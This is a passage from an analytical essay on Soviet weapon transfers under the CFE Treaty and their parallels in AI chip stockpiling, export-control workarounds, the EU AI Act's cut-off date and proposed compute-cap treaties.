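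This promise was much easier for the United States to make than it would have been for the Soviet Union. The 836 tanks were about a twentieth of the number the Soviet Union had moved, and they had gone to the Gulf for a war unrelated to the treaty. Cascading also let allies meet the extra liability by scrapping their oldest tanks. The US government may well have wanted to protect its own position while complaining about the Soviet removals. Even so, the promise shows that a state could send weapons out of Europe for a good military reason without lowering the amount it had to destroy.

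### The limit on naval aircraft

The negotiators had foreseen that a state might reassign aircraft to its navy. The Soviet navy flew combat aircraft from bases on land, and Moscow considered these equivalent to the aircraft on NATO's carriers. It wanted the treaty either to exclude the Soviet naval aircraft or to limit NATO's carrier aircraft as well. NATO refused to discuss the carriers, which were outside the treaty's area, because it did not want to commit to naval arms control.

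The two sides settled this in New York in early October 1990. Moscow dropped its demands for limits on carrier aircraft and for separate ceilings on interceptors and combat trainers. NATO accepted a higher overall ceiling of 6,800 combat aircraft for each group. The political declaration allowed each group 430 land-based naval aircraft on top of this ceiling.

The declaration limited any one country to 400 land-based naval combat aircraft, which restricted how much a state could gain by reassigning aircraft to its navy. Based on its declared holdings, the Soviet Union had to give up 1,461 aircraft. Even if its navy had started with no land-based combat aircraft, it could have kept only 400 of them by transferring them there. The Soviet Union made a similar political promise to keep no more than 300 Tu-22M bombers, which NATO called the Backfire, outside the navy and 200 in it worldwide.

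The negotiators set no such limit for naval tanks and artillery. They needed one for naval aircraft because they had excluded those from the treaty's count and wanted to keep the exception from growing. Naval tanks and artillery already counted under Article III, and a separate allowance might have suggested that they did not. The omission was therefore reasonable, but if a government rejected the other states' reading of Article III, nothing in the agreements limited how many tanks it could assign to its marines.

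The June 1991 statement filled this gap by capping the tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles of the naval and coastal forces and counting them within the Soviet maximum. This was stricter than the arrangement for aircraft, which gave the navy an extra allowance and was only politically binding. If the negotiators had put a similar cap in the 1990 treaty and specified there that naval ground weapons counted, the Soviet Union would have found it much harder to claim they were exempt.

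## The promise to destroy weapons east of the Urals

In the autumn of 1990 the American government knew roughly how many weapons the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals. It accepted that the transfers broke no rule, but it could still ask what would happen to them. On 14 June 1991, seven months after the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Russia inherited the promise and finished carrying it out in June 2003.

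### Signing without a guarantee

The United States began asking for assurances in the summer of 1990. By the time the treaty was ready, according to the Heritage Foundation, Secretary of State James Baker had received only "vague assurances" that the Soviet Union would destroy or convert most of the transferred weapons. If Soviet officials did tell him this, they later promised much less.

Five days before the signing, the foundation's analyst Jay Kosminsky argued that President Bush should refuse to sign without a binding side agreement requiring the Soviet Union to destroy all the weapons it had withdrawn beyond the Urals since the talks opened in March 1989. For those weapons, the agreement would have worked like an earlier reference date.

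Kosminsky's main concern was the balance of forces in a crisis. He expected the Soviet Union to have about 13,500 tanks in Europe even within the treaty's limits, compared with about 5,000 for Germany, 1,350 for France and 1,000 for Britain. It would also have the weapons beyond the Urals, and no other European country would have a comparable reserve. Most American troops would probably have gone home, across an ocean from the front. He also thought the transfers had badly damaged the atmosphere for later talks on deeper cuts.

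He wrote that the transferred weapons came close to, or perhaps exceeded, what the treaty would allow all of NATO. The artillery did exceed NATO's ceiling, with 25,000 pieces sent east against a limit of 20,000. The transferred tanks came to 82 per cent of NATO's ceiling and the armoured combat vehicles to about half.

Kosminsky admitted that the equipment might rust in fields and that the Soviet Union was close to collapse, but he did not want NATO to rely on either. But the prospect of collapse was also a reason to sign quickly. The treaty still obliged the Soviet Union to give up 19,689 weapons and admit inspectors, and a later government might not have offered the same terms.

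NATO could also still apply pressure after the signing, because every signatory had to ratify the treaty. The United States used this leverage in the dispute over the weapons of the naval and coastal forces. Bush later told the Senate that the governments had "also dealt with" the withdrawals beyond the Urals when they settled that dispute. But while the other signatories could argue that the treaty already covered the naval and coastal weapons, they had no such claim to the weapons in Siberia and had to ask for a concession.

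### Why the generals were not alarmed

American commanders did not think the stored equipment would let the Soviet Union attack quickly. NATO's General Galvin expected that mobilising with it would take months and that preparing an attack on Western Europe would take even longer. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that NATO would keep the advantage "even in the most dire cheating scenario".

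The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, which FAS hosts online, measures such a reserve by how many complete divisions it could equip, since a future war in Europe would involve perhaps 50 to 100 divisions or more. The committee estimated that 20,000 weapons would equip about 25 divisions, or 800 for each.

By that measure, the 36,500 weapons the Soviet Union had stored or set aside for replacement and repair would have equipped about 45 divisions. But 23,400 of them were artillery pieces and only 4,700 were armoured combat vehicles, or about 100 per division. To fill those divisions, the Soviet army would have had to find soldiers and many more vehicles elsewhere. The other 20,800 weapons had gone to units in the east, which already had troops.

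Soviet officers also gave a less threatening explanation for the transfers. Galvin told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that when he asked General Moiseyev why the weapons had moved, Moiseyev called it a management problem. He said the army was shrinking and had, in Galvin's words, "parked" the equipment until it knew what it needed. It would keep the best weapons in the east, replace older ones there and use some for spare parts. Moiseyev had an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the large number of weapons that went to eastern units.

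At another hearing that July, a speaker told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the failure to require full destruction might be the treaty's biggest flaw. The speaker also thought dwelling on it would be "morbid self-flagellation", since the problem existed only because Soviet forces were leaving Eastern Europe so quickly. This is a fair point about NATO's overall position, but it does not justify letting the Soviet Union keep weapons it would otherwise have had to destroy.

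### What the Soviet Union promised

The Soviet Union made its promise in a statement to the Joint Consultative Group. It set a minimum for each category of ground weapon.

| Category | Moved beyond the Urals | Of these, in storage or set aside for repair | To destroy or convert | Share of the number moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16,400 | 8,400 | 6,000 | 37% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 4,700 | 1,500 | 9% |
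| Artillery | 25,000 | 23,400 | 7,000 | 28% |
| All three | 57,300 | 36,500 | 14,500 | 25% |

Over the whole transfer, the share was

14,500 ÷ 57,300 ≈ 0.25, or about a quarter.

If the other 42,800 weapons had stayed in Europe, the treaty would have required the Soviet Union to give up the same number there. Instead, the Soviet Union said only that it would gradually use up the stored weapons and eliminate more equipment as it wore out, which most armies do anyway.

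The Soviet Union promised to choose the 14,500 weapons "from among" its weapons of the limited types beyond the Urals, whether or not they had moved there from Europe. It already had thousands of older tanks there facing China, so it could keep a modern tank from Germany and scrap an old one that had never been in Europe. The promise was looser than Galvin's description of the 14,500 as part of the 57,000 that had moved.

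The Soviet Union also promised not to use the transferred weapons to create a strategic reserve or operational groupings, and not to store them in sets for whole military formations. Such a set holds one division's tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, so that arriving troops can collect them and leave together. The United States kept such sets in Europe for troops who would fly in during a crisis. If the Soviet army stored each category separately, it would have to gather equipment from different places before moving it back, which would make a return slower and easier to notice.

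Galvin said Moiseyev had given Powell a similar assurance and had told him that the equipment "would not be given out to units". That cannot have been true of all the equipment, because the Soviet Union had already said that 20,800 of the weapons had gone to units. Moiseyev may have meant only the stored equipment, or only newly created units.

The Soviet Union would tell the other signatories beforehand how many weapons it would destroy and where. As in the settlement on the naval and coastal forces, it would provide "sufficient visible evidence" that it had destroyed them or made them militarily unusable, but foreign inspectors had no right to attend the destruction. Other states would have to rely mainly on satellites, which could show a row of wrecked tanks but not whether those tanks had ever been in Europe.

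When the treaty entered into force, the Soviet Union would also report the locations and numbers of the stored weapons as of 1 July 1991. It did not promise to update the list, but analysts would know from it which depots to watch.

The promise was only politically binding. In a letter of 25 November 1991, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Resolution of Ratification to the CFE Treaty* (1991), Bush called the promise about the 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals a "political commitment" and distinguished it from the legally binding agreement to reduce some 3,700 more weapons inside the area. The history of CFE inspections on the FAS website calls the promise a "legal declaration", but this seems to be a mistake.

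The Foreign Relations Committee also saw the promise to destroy 14,500 weapons as a way for the Soviet Union to "make amends" for weapons it had left out of its declaration. That was almost four times the number of ground weapons, about 3,800, that American analysts had reason to think were missing. But a country can scrap old tanks in Siberia without correcting its count in Europe, and the committee still wanted the American government to pursue the missing weapons.

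### If the weapons came back

Every American official who testified to the committee thought the equipment east of the Urals was the most likely source of a serious violation. Senator Joseph Biden asked Baker whether breaking the promise could justify leaving the treaty. Baker replied that the United States could withdraw over "a substantial violation of a major political commitment". But the American government would not say how serious a breach would have to be.

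The committee therefore attached a condition to the Senate's approval. The United States would treat "militarily significant actions inconsistent with" the promise as possible grounds for a response under Article XIX, which allowed states to withdraw. After any such action, the president had to report to the Senate on how the country should respond.

This condition was weaker than the one on naval and coastal weapons, which treated any inconsistent action as equivalent to a violation of the treaty. It would plainly have applied if the Soviet army had assembled the stored weapons into divisions and begun exercises, but if the army had only destroyed too few old tanks, other states would have found it hard to call the delay militarily significant.

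U.S. withdrawal was also an awkward remedy, because the treaty might then have collapsed and freed the Soviet Union from its ceilings in Europe. The committee thought that a massive build-up beyond the Urals would probably be as easy to detect as one in Europe, but that the Western reaction "could be more problematic".

The Soviet Union could also have lawfully brought weapons back during the 40-month reduction period, if it reported them, because the ceilings did not yet apply. The American government had wanted this freedom so that NATO members could pass equipment to one another. It also doubted that states could check interim limits without great effort. The committee disagreed and recommended a political commitment against any substantial build-up during the period. The Soviet promise on storage made it harder to bring weapons back quickly but did not forbid bringing them back slowly.

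### Twelve years instead of four and a half

The Soviet Union and then Russia would have had to eliminate about 270 weapons a month to meet the deadline of 31 December 1995. The inspection history hosted by FAS records little activity in 1992–93, a slight increase the following year and a steady low level in 1994–95. Some of the transferred weapons were in Kazakhstan, which became independent in December 1991 and had its own difficulties disposing of them.

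In January 1995 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress it had "serious concern" about the "pace and validation" of the Russian reductions. The agency complained about the pace again in July.

Six weeks before the deadline, the Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that his country would miss it. He said destroying so many weapons was too expensive and asked for three more years, until December 1998. He added that the equipment was no threat, because weather and lack of maintenance had made it practically useless.

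Both arguments have some force. Many of the tanks were already in poor condition in 1990, so after five more winters a good number were probably not worth repairing. Destruction did cost money, though not an enormous amount for a large state. At the US Army's price of about $10,000 a tank, cutting up 6,000 would have cost $60 million. But Kharchenko was also asking other governments to accept a claim they could not easily check from space, because a satellite can show that a tank has stood in the same place for years but not whether its engine will start.

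The Joint Consultative Group discussed the request but did not agree on it. The states settled the matter at a conference in Vienna in May 1996, where Russia made a new statement and set itself a deadline of 2000. Russia said it would supply documents showing what it had destroyed or converted. It would also display tanks and armoured vehicles that had been left outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open, and invite foreign experts to examine them, at the experts' own expense, before Russia scrapped them.

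These terms gave other states better evidence than the 1991 promise had. Experts could look inside a vehicle and judge its condition, and an open engine cover would let in more rain and snow. Russia also benefited, because it could let the weather partly destroy the tanks and postpone the expense of cutting them up.

Russia made its promise conditional on "the availability of financial resources", which gave it an excuse for further delay. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996), the other states nevertheless welcomed Russia's statement. They did not want the condition to weaken other arms control obligations, and the chairman recorded an understanding that it did not affect them, according to Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997).

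The conference also dealt with Russia's failure to keep within the treaty's limits for its northern and southern flanks, and gave Russia until May 1999 to meet revised limits. Hansard (1996) records the British minister David Davis telling Parliament that the agreements had "resolved" both cases of Russian non-compliance, but the case of the weapons beyond the Urals had not yet been settled.

NATO and Russia recognised that Russia might not destroy enough tanks by 2000. The Arms Control Association reports that they agreed to let it temporarily substitute up to 2,300 armoured combat vehicles. If Russia used the whole allowance, it could reach the total of 14,500 with

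6,000 − 2,300 = 3,700 tanks.

Russia would still have to destroy the other 2,300 tanks afterwards, so the substitution gave it more time but did not reduce the total.

On 7 June 2003 Russia announced that it had finished, and the United States and its allies confirmed this. NATO (2006) also said on behalf of its members that Russia had met the obligation "by mid-2003". The work took twelve years instead of four and a half, at an average of about 100 weapons a month.

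The published totals are harder to reconcile. Lachowski (2003), in *Conventional arms control in Europe*, reports that by 1 January 2003 all the treaty's members together had scrapped or converted more than 63,500 weapons, of which 52,252 were inside the treaty's area. That leaves about 11,250 outside it. But the two Soviet commitments of June 1991 required

14,500 + 1,492 = 15,992 weapons

to be eliminated there. NATO's statement, three years later, puts the number at some 20,000. The substitute vehicles could account for up to 2,300 of the excess, and the Russian army may have scrapped other worn-out equipment. The total for January 2003 probably left out some weapons, such as tanks that Russia had already made unusable but had not yet cut up.

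### What the promise achieved

Before the promise, the Soviet Union had to give up or alter 21,966 ground weapons, 18,228 under the treaty and 3,738 under the settlement on the naval and coastal forces. The promise raised the total to 36,466. If the transferred weapons had stayed in Europe, the total would have been 79,266, so the promise raised the share of that number from 28 per cent to 46 per cent.

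This overstates the gain. Some of the 14,500 may have been old weapons that were always in Asia, and the army would probably have scrapped many of them eventually without any promise. The political benefits came sooner. The promise helped clear the way for ratification in 1991, which allowed the inspections and the much larger reductions in Europe to go ahead. It also gave other governments a standard against which to criticise Russia when it fell behind.

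The Russian army's decline did more to remove the danger than the promise did. According to Lachowski, in January 2003 Russia had 598,277 military personnel in the treaty's area, well under half of the 1,450,000 it was allowed. It had 4,982 tanks there and a ceiling of 6,350, so it could have brought 1,368 back from the east without exceeding its overall limit. Across tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, it had room for a total of 3,815 more weapons. With so much of its allowance unused, Russia had little need for a hidden reserve.

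Kosminsky had foreseen both the rust and the collapse, and he was right that NATO could not count on them in November 1990. Weather ruins equipment only if an army neglects it, and the eastern units had more reason to maintain the weapons they had received. With more money, the Soviet Union could have kept many of the others under cover. NATO's decision to accept a weak promise turned out well largely because the Soviet Union broke up thirteen months after signing the treaty.

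Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in December 2007. Its Foreign Ministry said at the time that it was still prepared to discuss the treaty, according to The Moscow Times' *CFE Treaty Frozen but Russia Ready for Talks*. In March 2015 the ministry announced that Russia was also leaving the Joint Consultative Group, according to Euronews' *Moscow 'completely' ends actions under CFE arms treaty* (2015). Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members responded by suspending the treaty.

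## AI chips bought, moved or redesigned ahead of rules

No treaty limits computing power, so no government has yet prepared for one the way the Soviet Union prepared for the CFE. The closest documented parallel is how companies, mostly Chinese, have responded to American export controls. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's. It has tightened the rules several times, and buyers have often anticipated the next change.

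These export controls differ from the CFE Treaty in two ways. The Soviet Union negotiated its limits and got limits on NATO in return, but the United States imposes its controls on China, which never agreed to them, so a Chinese company that stocks up before a deadline breaks no promise. The treaty also capped the weapons a state held, while an export control restricts what a buyer can obtain after it takes effect. Chinese companies can keep the chips they already have, so they gain by having more of them when a control begins, whereas the Soviet Union gained by having fewer weapons in the treaty area on the reference date.

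### The rush for H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits. It was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy in early 2025. According to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban on the chip. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China.

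What we know about the orders comes from unnamed people. One told Nikkei Asia that the rush orders exceeded $12 billion. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* relays a report, based on two people, of at least $16 billion in the first three months of the year. The deliveries are on firmer ground, because they appear in company accounts. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion that quarter before the licence requirement, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. Fortune (2025) adds that the company expected to lose about $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter. Together these come to

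4.6 + 2.5 + 8.0 = $15.1 billion.

The periods do not match exactly, but the total is close enough to the reported orders to make them believable.

So the buyers received a little over a third of what they had ordered. A million chips for $12 billion is $12,000 each, and at that price $4.6 billion would buy about 380,000. Nikkei Asia put the H20 at roughly a tenth of the training power of the H100, the chip Nvidia cut down to make it. At that ratio, the delivered chips had the computing performance of about 38,000 H100s, or 38,000 "H100-equivalents".

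Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025) compared the $16 billion in orders with Nvidia's average revenue from China the year before, about $4.3 billion a quarter. That is a fair measure of how sharply orders rose, but not of how many chips arrived. The $4.6 billion of sales took place in a little over ten weeks, a rate only about a third higher than the previous year's average. This slightly understates the stockpiling, because some of it had begun in that earlier year.

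The buying was lawful. "After all, it wasn't banned at the time", a Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia. Buyers also had a commercial motive, because the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had sharply increased demand for computing power. As with the Soviet withdrawals, there was both a real need and a wish to get ahead of a rule, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

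The Chinese purchases resemble the Soviet transfers in their timing. But the Soviet army already owned its tanks and could keep moving them until the day of signature, while the Chinese companies depended on a foreign supplier whose government could stop its sales at once. The American government ended H20 sales in April and let Nvidia resume sales to China later that year without needing anyone's consent, whereas NATO would have needed Soviet consent to bring the reference date forward.

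### Memory bought in the last month

Washington gave more warning when it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Without HBM, Chinese factories could make processors but not finished AI chips. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld reported for Reuters in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more HBM since early that year (*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, 2024). One of their three sources said China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

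BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) took effect four months later, on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the part on memory until 31 December. They could therefore keep selling memory for another 29 days.

Samsung apparently made full use of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that it shipped 7 million stacks to China in the gap, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Counting other suppliers and routes, they put China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The last-minute shipments alone would then have been enough for

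7 million ÷ (13 million ÷ 1.6 million) ≈ 860,000 chips,

which is more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all types that they expected Huawei to ship in the whole of 2025. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million stacks at probably more than $1 billion.

These figures are analysts' estimates, not customs records or Samsung's accounts. The article is also unclear about the period. It first assigns the 7 million to the month between announcement and enforcement, then describes Samsung as exporting as much as it could "in that one quarter", which would include October and November. Even if the shipments took three months, a large share of the stockpile arrived at the end, after months of signals from the government and the press that the restriction was coming.

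Selling memory before 31 December was lawful in itself, because BIS had chosen that date, but Huawei was already under separate American restrictions. The article describes other Chinese customers passing Samsung's memory on to Huawei. TrendForce also cites a suggestion from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei may have bought a significant part of its stock through shell companies. If so, some of the purchases may have broken those restrictions regardless of their date.

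Patel and colleagues report that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the unpackaged silicon for its Ascend chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei combined these dies with the memory, so a finished Ascend chip could contain both an illegally obtained die and memory that someone had bought lawfully ahead of a deadline.

This episode resembles the last Soviet removals before the CFE signing, except that the Soviet tanks were still there years later, while Huawei used up its stockpiled memory as it built chips. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run short by the end of 2025, and expected Chinese production in 2026 to supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. The stockpile delayed the control's effect by about a year.

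The gap was longer for chip-manufacturing tools. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or not at all, so Chinese factories could order years' worth of equipment from Japanese suppliers after American ones had to stop selling it. CXMT, China's main memory maker, also stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which had not happened by September 2025. A company can prepare for a rule that never comes, which is one reason preparation alone is weak evidence of bad faith.

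### Chips and packages designed around the definition

The first American rule, in October 2022, restricted chips based partly on how quickly they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, which could do much the same calculations but fell outside the rule.

A year later, BIS rewrote the definition and dropped connection speed as a test, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The new rule restricted any chip that exceeded either the old limit on computing performance or a new limit on "performance density", which is performance relative to chip size. BIS added the second limit because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips, each below the first limit, into a system as powerful as the restricted chips.

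Nvidia then released the H20, which met the new definition too. This time the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and BIS left the thresholds unchanged.

Nvidia's design of the H20 resembles the CFE case of the Soviet Union converting MT-LB troop carriers into tractors. Nvidia and the Soviet army each gave up one feature and kept most of the machine, although the H20's buyers lost more than the Soviet army did, at least for training AI models. The treaty's drafters had agreed to the Soviet conversion, while Nvidia worked from a published definition and took the risk that BIS would change it.

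BIS could also change the rule quickly because it needed no other party's agreement, but it could not recall the H800s already sold. A Hong Kong engineer told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that many large Chinese models still relied on H100s and H800s from earlier purchases. Each redesign let sales continue until the next rule, and the chips sold in the meantime stayed in use.

A later case involved high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The December 2024 rule covered HBM sold on its own, but not HBM inside a chip whose computing performance was below the limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which also published the estimates of Huawei's stockpile, reported that a distributor, CoAsia Electronics, was shipping Samsung's HBM to Faraday, a chip-design company. Faraday had a contractor package it with a cheap logic chip and send it to China. SemiAnalysis later described these products as non-functional, which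 suggests that the buyers wanted only the memory.

This was nominally a redesign to fit a definition, but it looks more like smuggling, which is what SemiAnalysis came to call it. A government might argue that a chip that does not work is only a container for the memory. The MT-LB conversion, by contrast, was meant to produce a working tractor. Patel and colleagues believed that the trade had stopped by September 2025, after they had reported it to officials and then in public.

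### Training on chips in other countries

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still use them abroad. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. This stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries, but the rule did not mention renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ranks of AI chip importers, and that data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers.

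The Irish Times reported in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) that some of the largest Chinese technology companies had moved model training offshore this way. They increasingly used Chinese chips for inference, the work of answering users' requests, and kept Nvidia's for training. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. To reach a third, Chinese companies would now have to find a way round the rule BIS issued in November 2026.

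Like the Soviet move beyond the Urals, this put equipment where a rule did not reach, but the chips can still be used from a distance. An engineer in Beijing can log in to a server in Malaysia, send it code and data, and copy back the finished model, whereas a tank in Siberia was of no immediate use in Europe. The main obstacle is legal, since Chinese companies may not take private data out of the country and so cannot use it for training abroad.

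The Soviet transfers at least made a surprise attack on NATO harder. Keeping chips outside China gave the United States no such benefit if Chinese companies could use them every day, but it did provide a possible way to cut those companies off. The Soviet Union owned the weapons beyond the Urals and controlled the land they stood on, whereas a Chinese company renting chips abroad can lose access as soon as the chips' owner, the owner's government or the United States stops the service, though it keeps any models it has already trained.

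### Closing the rental market

By early November 2026 Chinese companies expected this to happen. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access, and a scandal at Nvidia had increased the political pressure. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, describes companies asking data centres abroad about reserving capacity. One major cloud provider was still discussing whether to do so. Two of the sources said traders in China's grey market had begun stockpiling restricted chips. The report does not show that anyone secured a large contract in time.

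They had only days. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. BIS expresses the threshold in total processing performance, its standard measure of computing power, and sets it at 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is

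12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips also exceed the rule's threshold. Large AI clusters have tens of thousands of chips, so a company can rent at most a few per cent of such a cluster before the rule applies.

The rule also covers chips that are already in place. A foreign data centre needs authorisation to switch existing chips to this kind of service, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that centres that already provided "significant" computing power to such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The wording does not seem to extend this period to customers that had only reserved capacity. Goods in transit have a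 separate 30-day grace period.

Whether the earlier renting was lawful is now disputed. BIS says its 2023 rule already required a licence for a Chinese company to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that "the service of providing computational capacity" was not subject to the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The Senate has not passed the bill.

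Given this record, companies had good reason to believe that they could rent chips. A data centre operator might still have breached the 2023 rule by importing chips mainly for one Chinese customer, since that is closer to buying them "for an entity" in China. Even then, a court might not accept BIS's reading of the rule.

The Soviet Union and the other 21 CFE states had a similar dispute over what Article III had always meant. BIS has weaker support for its reading of the old rule than those 21 states had for their reading of Article III. But BIS could issue a new rule without China's agreement, while the 21 states had to negotiate with the Soviet Union.

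Chinese companies are already looking for gaps in the new rule. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some are exploring access to data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities "without obvious ties to China". Access in the United States is possible because the rule restricts exports, and a chip in an American data centre has not left the country. This resembles the Soviet reassignment of army divisions to the navy more than the transfers, because the user and the equipment stay the same while the name on the paperwork changes. The drafters tried to prevent this by requiring data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. If a centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the chip seller knew of the forbidden use.

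A data centre can also serve Chinese customers above the threshold without a licence if it provides computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, and the exporter reports the arrangement. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba do need these systems, just as the Soviet rocket forces did have missile bases to guard. But inspectors can see an armoured vehicle parked at a gate, whereas someone has to monitor the work a rented chip does to confirm that it is used only to recommend videos.

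In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial part of them went to China. The defendants have not been convicted. If the allegations are true, the diversion clearly broke rules already in force, unlike the Soviet transfers.

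Within a week of the new rule, bankers began to reconsider financing for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, who told AFP that the rule and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying US models amounted to a short-term "total lockdown". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. It is too early to know how much renting will move to places or corporate structures that the rule does not cover.

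### A cut-off date in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives models already on the market more time to comply. Under Article 111, a company that placed a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, on the European market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for such models. Models released later had to meet those duties from the start, although the European Commission could not impose fines for the first year. A developer with a nearly finished model could therefore gain up to two years by releasing it in July 2025 instead of August.

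Timing a release to get the extra time would be lawful, because the Act offers it openly. But there appears to be no public evidence that any company did this. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify, which suggests that at least one leading developer did not value the longer period much. Even a cluster of releases in late July would not have proved that companies were trying to qualify, since developers release models throughout the year and watch one another's dates closely. Proof would probably have to come from a company's own planning documents.

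The date works somewhat like the CFE Treaty's signature date, because a few days' difference changes what the owner has to do. But the benefit of being early is much smaller. A tank that left Europe before 19 November 1990 never counted toward the reductions the Soviet Union had to make, while an older AI model must still comply eventually. Developers also replace their models quickly, and a successor released after the date gets no extra time, so few companies are likely to depend on a model from before August 2025 by August 2027.

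## Writing a compute cap that earlier moves cannot defeat

Researchers have drafted several treaties to limit AI computing power, but no government has adopted one. The first drafts borrowed mainly from nuclear and chemical arms control. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compared nuclear arms control with AI treaties partly because both would require states to verify nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses.

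A much fuller text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs and put most AI chips under inspection. It cites many precedents, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START nuclear treaties, but not the CFE Treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the research organisation RAND, cites the CFE Treaty's verification measures in an appendix. The lessons of the Soviet transfers for a starting count of chips are therefore inferences from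 the CFE record, and no AI negotiation has tested them.

### What the MIRI draft would count

The MIRI draft limits how much computation goes into training a model, not how many chips a country owns. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. So that inspectors can check this, it requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same threshold.

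*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. Four set numerical thresholds for training runs, processing speed or cluster size. The two outright bans based on processing speed are set at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. None of these thresholds is a ceiling on a whole country's stock, which is what the CFE Treaty set for tanks.

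Under the MIRI draft, each party would have 120 days from entry into force to register its clusters, including the location, type and number of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It would then update the register every 90 days. Any transfer would need 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body, and sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. But the draft sets no reference date before entry into force, so a chip that leaves a member country before then would never enter the register. The CFE Treaty had a similar weakness, although its reference date was earlier, on the day of signature.

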